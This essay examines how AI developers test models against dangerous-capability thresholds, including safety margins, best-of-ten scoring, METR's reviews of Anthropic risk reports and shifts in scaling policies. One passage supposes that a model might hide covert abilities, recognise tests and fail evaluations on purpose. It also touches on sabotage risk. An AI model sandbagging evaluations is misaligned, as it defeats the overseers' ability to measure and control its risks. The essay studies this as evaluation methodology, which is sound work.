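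The pass mark must also leave a margin, because outsiders may find better prompts and tools than the testers did, and models will improve before the next test. Suppose a 50% success rate on some proxy would be worrying, and the evaluator thinks that better elicitation could triple the odds of success and that progress before the next test could double them. Together these would multiply the odds by 6, so the pass mark must be odds of 1 to 6 instead of 1 to 1, which is a success rate of about 14%. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 14%, the evaluator needs no successes in 20 attempts, or no more than 8 in 100.

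The calculation is easy, but the factors of 3 and 2 are guesses. Anthropic's first policy had a fixed margin of this kind. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) below the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, partly because its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the margin and its techniques couldn't give confident predictions (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

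A later test shows how large the elicitation gap can be. Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a program run faster, and Anthropic's pass mark was a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. According to the system card, the model reached 427-fold with an experimental harness, more than twice its result in the standard setup. Testing only in the standard setup would have given a result below the pass mark.

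### Why the best of ten attempts suits a safety test

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a test of whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks. The company reasoned that a model that succeeded 10% of the time could probably be made to succeed much more often without much effort.

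This is pass@10, and it sets a low bar. A model with the same success rate on every task needs to succeed on only 6.7% of attempts to pass half the tasks. If each task were scored on a single attempt, the same model would score 6.7% and look harmless.

That bias is in the right direction for ruling an ability out, because it makes the developer more careful. A lucky success may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which wastes money and blocks some legitimate biology questions, but releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could be far worse. The same rule is misleading in an advertisement. A company could say that its agent "completes half of our tasks" when customers who tried each task once would see it fail 14 times in 15. Picking the best result also inflated scores on Chatbot Arena.

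Ten tries are not always enough to rule out an ability, though, since a model with a 10% success rate still fails all ten about a third of the time. The best of ten tries is also a better measure of danger for a computer attack that someone can easily repeat until it works than for a biological weapon. Each attempt at a weapon takes time and materials, and a novice may not be able to tell which of ten sets of instructions is right.

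Anthropic has not used this rule everywhere. One research test for Claude Opus 4 used 42 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would each take an engineer more than an hour. To pass, the model had to solve an average of at least 21 tasks over ten runs, and Opus 4 averaged 16.6. An average gives less protection against under-elicitation than counting every task the model solved at least once.

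### Sixteen members of staff

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its automated research tests, so the company could no longer use low scores to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but conceded that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to establish and required more subjective judgments than it would like. As with Opus 4, it took extra precautions, this time by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

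METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence, criticising its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

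The miscount makes little difference to the statistics. If the respondents were a random sample of staff, 16 noes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff saying yes. With 15 noes, the limit is 18%. A much larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure what staff believe about the model. They could all be wrong in the same way, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. The survey question also didn't cover whether AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone, a danger METR thought important.

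METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The lack of such reports is useful evidence, but it builds up only after release, when the decision has already been made.

### What replaced the saturated tests

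METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but they couldn't provide one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, which supports that judgment but doesn't quantify it.

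To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff who tracks the models' research abilities. METR added a few tests of its own, including one in which an agent does open-ended research and writes it up. With Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. METR said it was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

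If most of the benchmarks behind the 212 scores are saturated, or measure only tasks that a program can check, the scores are little evidence of how well a model chooses a research direction, which is where METR and Epoch have found models weakest. The interview can cover that, but the person answering works for the developer.

Judgments about other dangers depend on the same evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that models would pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. That reason no longer holds if Anthropic has underestimated those abilities.

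A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The bound on a success rate from repeated failures assumes that the model was trying. If it was failing on purpose, further failures would add no evidence about its ability.

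### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

Anthropic can measure how fast its models improve instead of determining what a model can do. It told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible".

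METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
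|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily satisfy the condition that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

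The baseline is also uncertain. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, but researchers were already using AI to write code in 2025. If that help raised the earlier rate, the true ratio is higher than 1.9. However, a benchmark index may rise faster than the abilities that matter for research, which are harder to train.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Under a rule like the one for Opus 4, that would probably have been enough to trigger the next level of precautions. The current policy instead counts the research threshold as met if Anthropic *determines* that it is met, so an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval leaves it uncrossed.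 Plausibility is still enough only on the question of whether AI caused the acceleration. So for automated research, much of the burden of proof has shifted back to those who think the danger has arrived.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 versions of the other two leading developers' policies have similar thresholds with different numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. It reaches Critical for self-improvement if, among other possibilities, a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. That is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicator thresholds, then slower investigations with experts. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for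 biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning for Opus 4 two months earlier.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". Its level for automated research includes AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost, whereas Anthropic allows a factor of 5 in cost. Google DeepMind runs early warning tests with lower alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. This keeps an explicit safety margin of the kind Anthropic stopped quantifying in 2024, although someone still has to judge how large it should be.

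### Vague thresholds and moving marks

Critics complain that nobody can test whether a model meets standards worded as "significantly help" or "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic largely agrees, and says in version 3.4 that it can't yet say in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it gave up fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that the best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

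The experience with Opus 4.6 partly supports this. The model beat the 300-fold speedup mark, but METR agreed that it couldn't automate research in key fields. A rule that relied on that mark alone would have raised a false alarm. Still, the company could publish the tests, the number of attempts and the pass marks shortly before it tests each model, and revise them for the next one. That would leave room for better tests while making it harder to choose a standard after seeing the result, as happened when Alexander declared victory early in the image bet.

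Critics have also accused Anthropic of weakening its rules as its models come close to triggering them, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* did around the release of Opus 4. Two months before the release, the company had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Eight days before the release, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It said that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might steal one.

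The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise and commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Amodei has defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Those reasons may justify removing the promise to pause, but not changing how the company measures whether a model has crossed a threshold.

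Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it. The July revision shows why such changes are hard to judge from outside. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August report, which concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. The new wording excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, so the revision may not have affected the conclusion. But a company that rewrites a threshold just before applying it can't expect readers to assume it acted in good faith. The April change is easier to defend because it cleared up a real ambiguity.

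### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both work for a company that earns money by releasing models. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company has concluded is over the research threshold. So if Anthropic decides that no model has crossed that threshold, the policy doesn't require outside review of the decision.

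There are some checks on this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

Outside reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public, as METR did over the staff survey and the factor of 2. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but other researchers can't check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.
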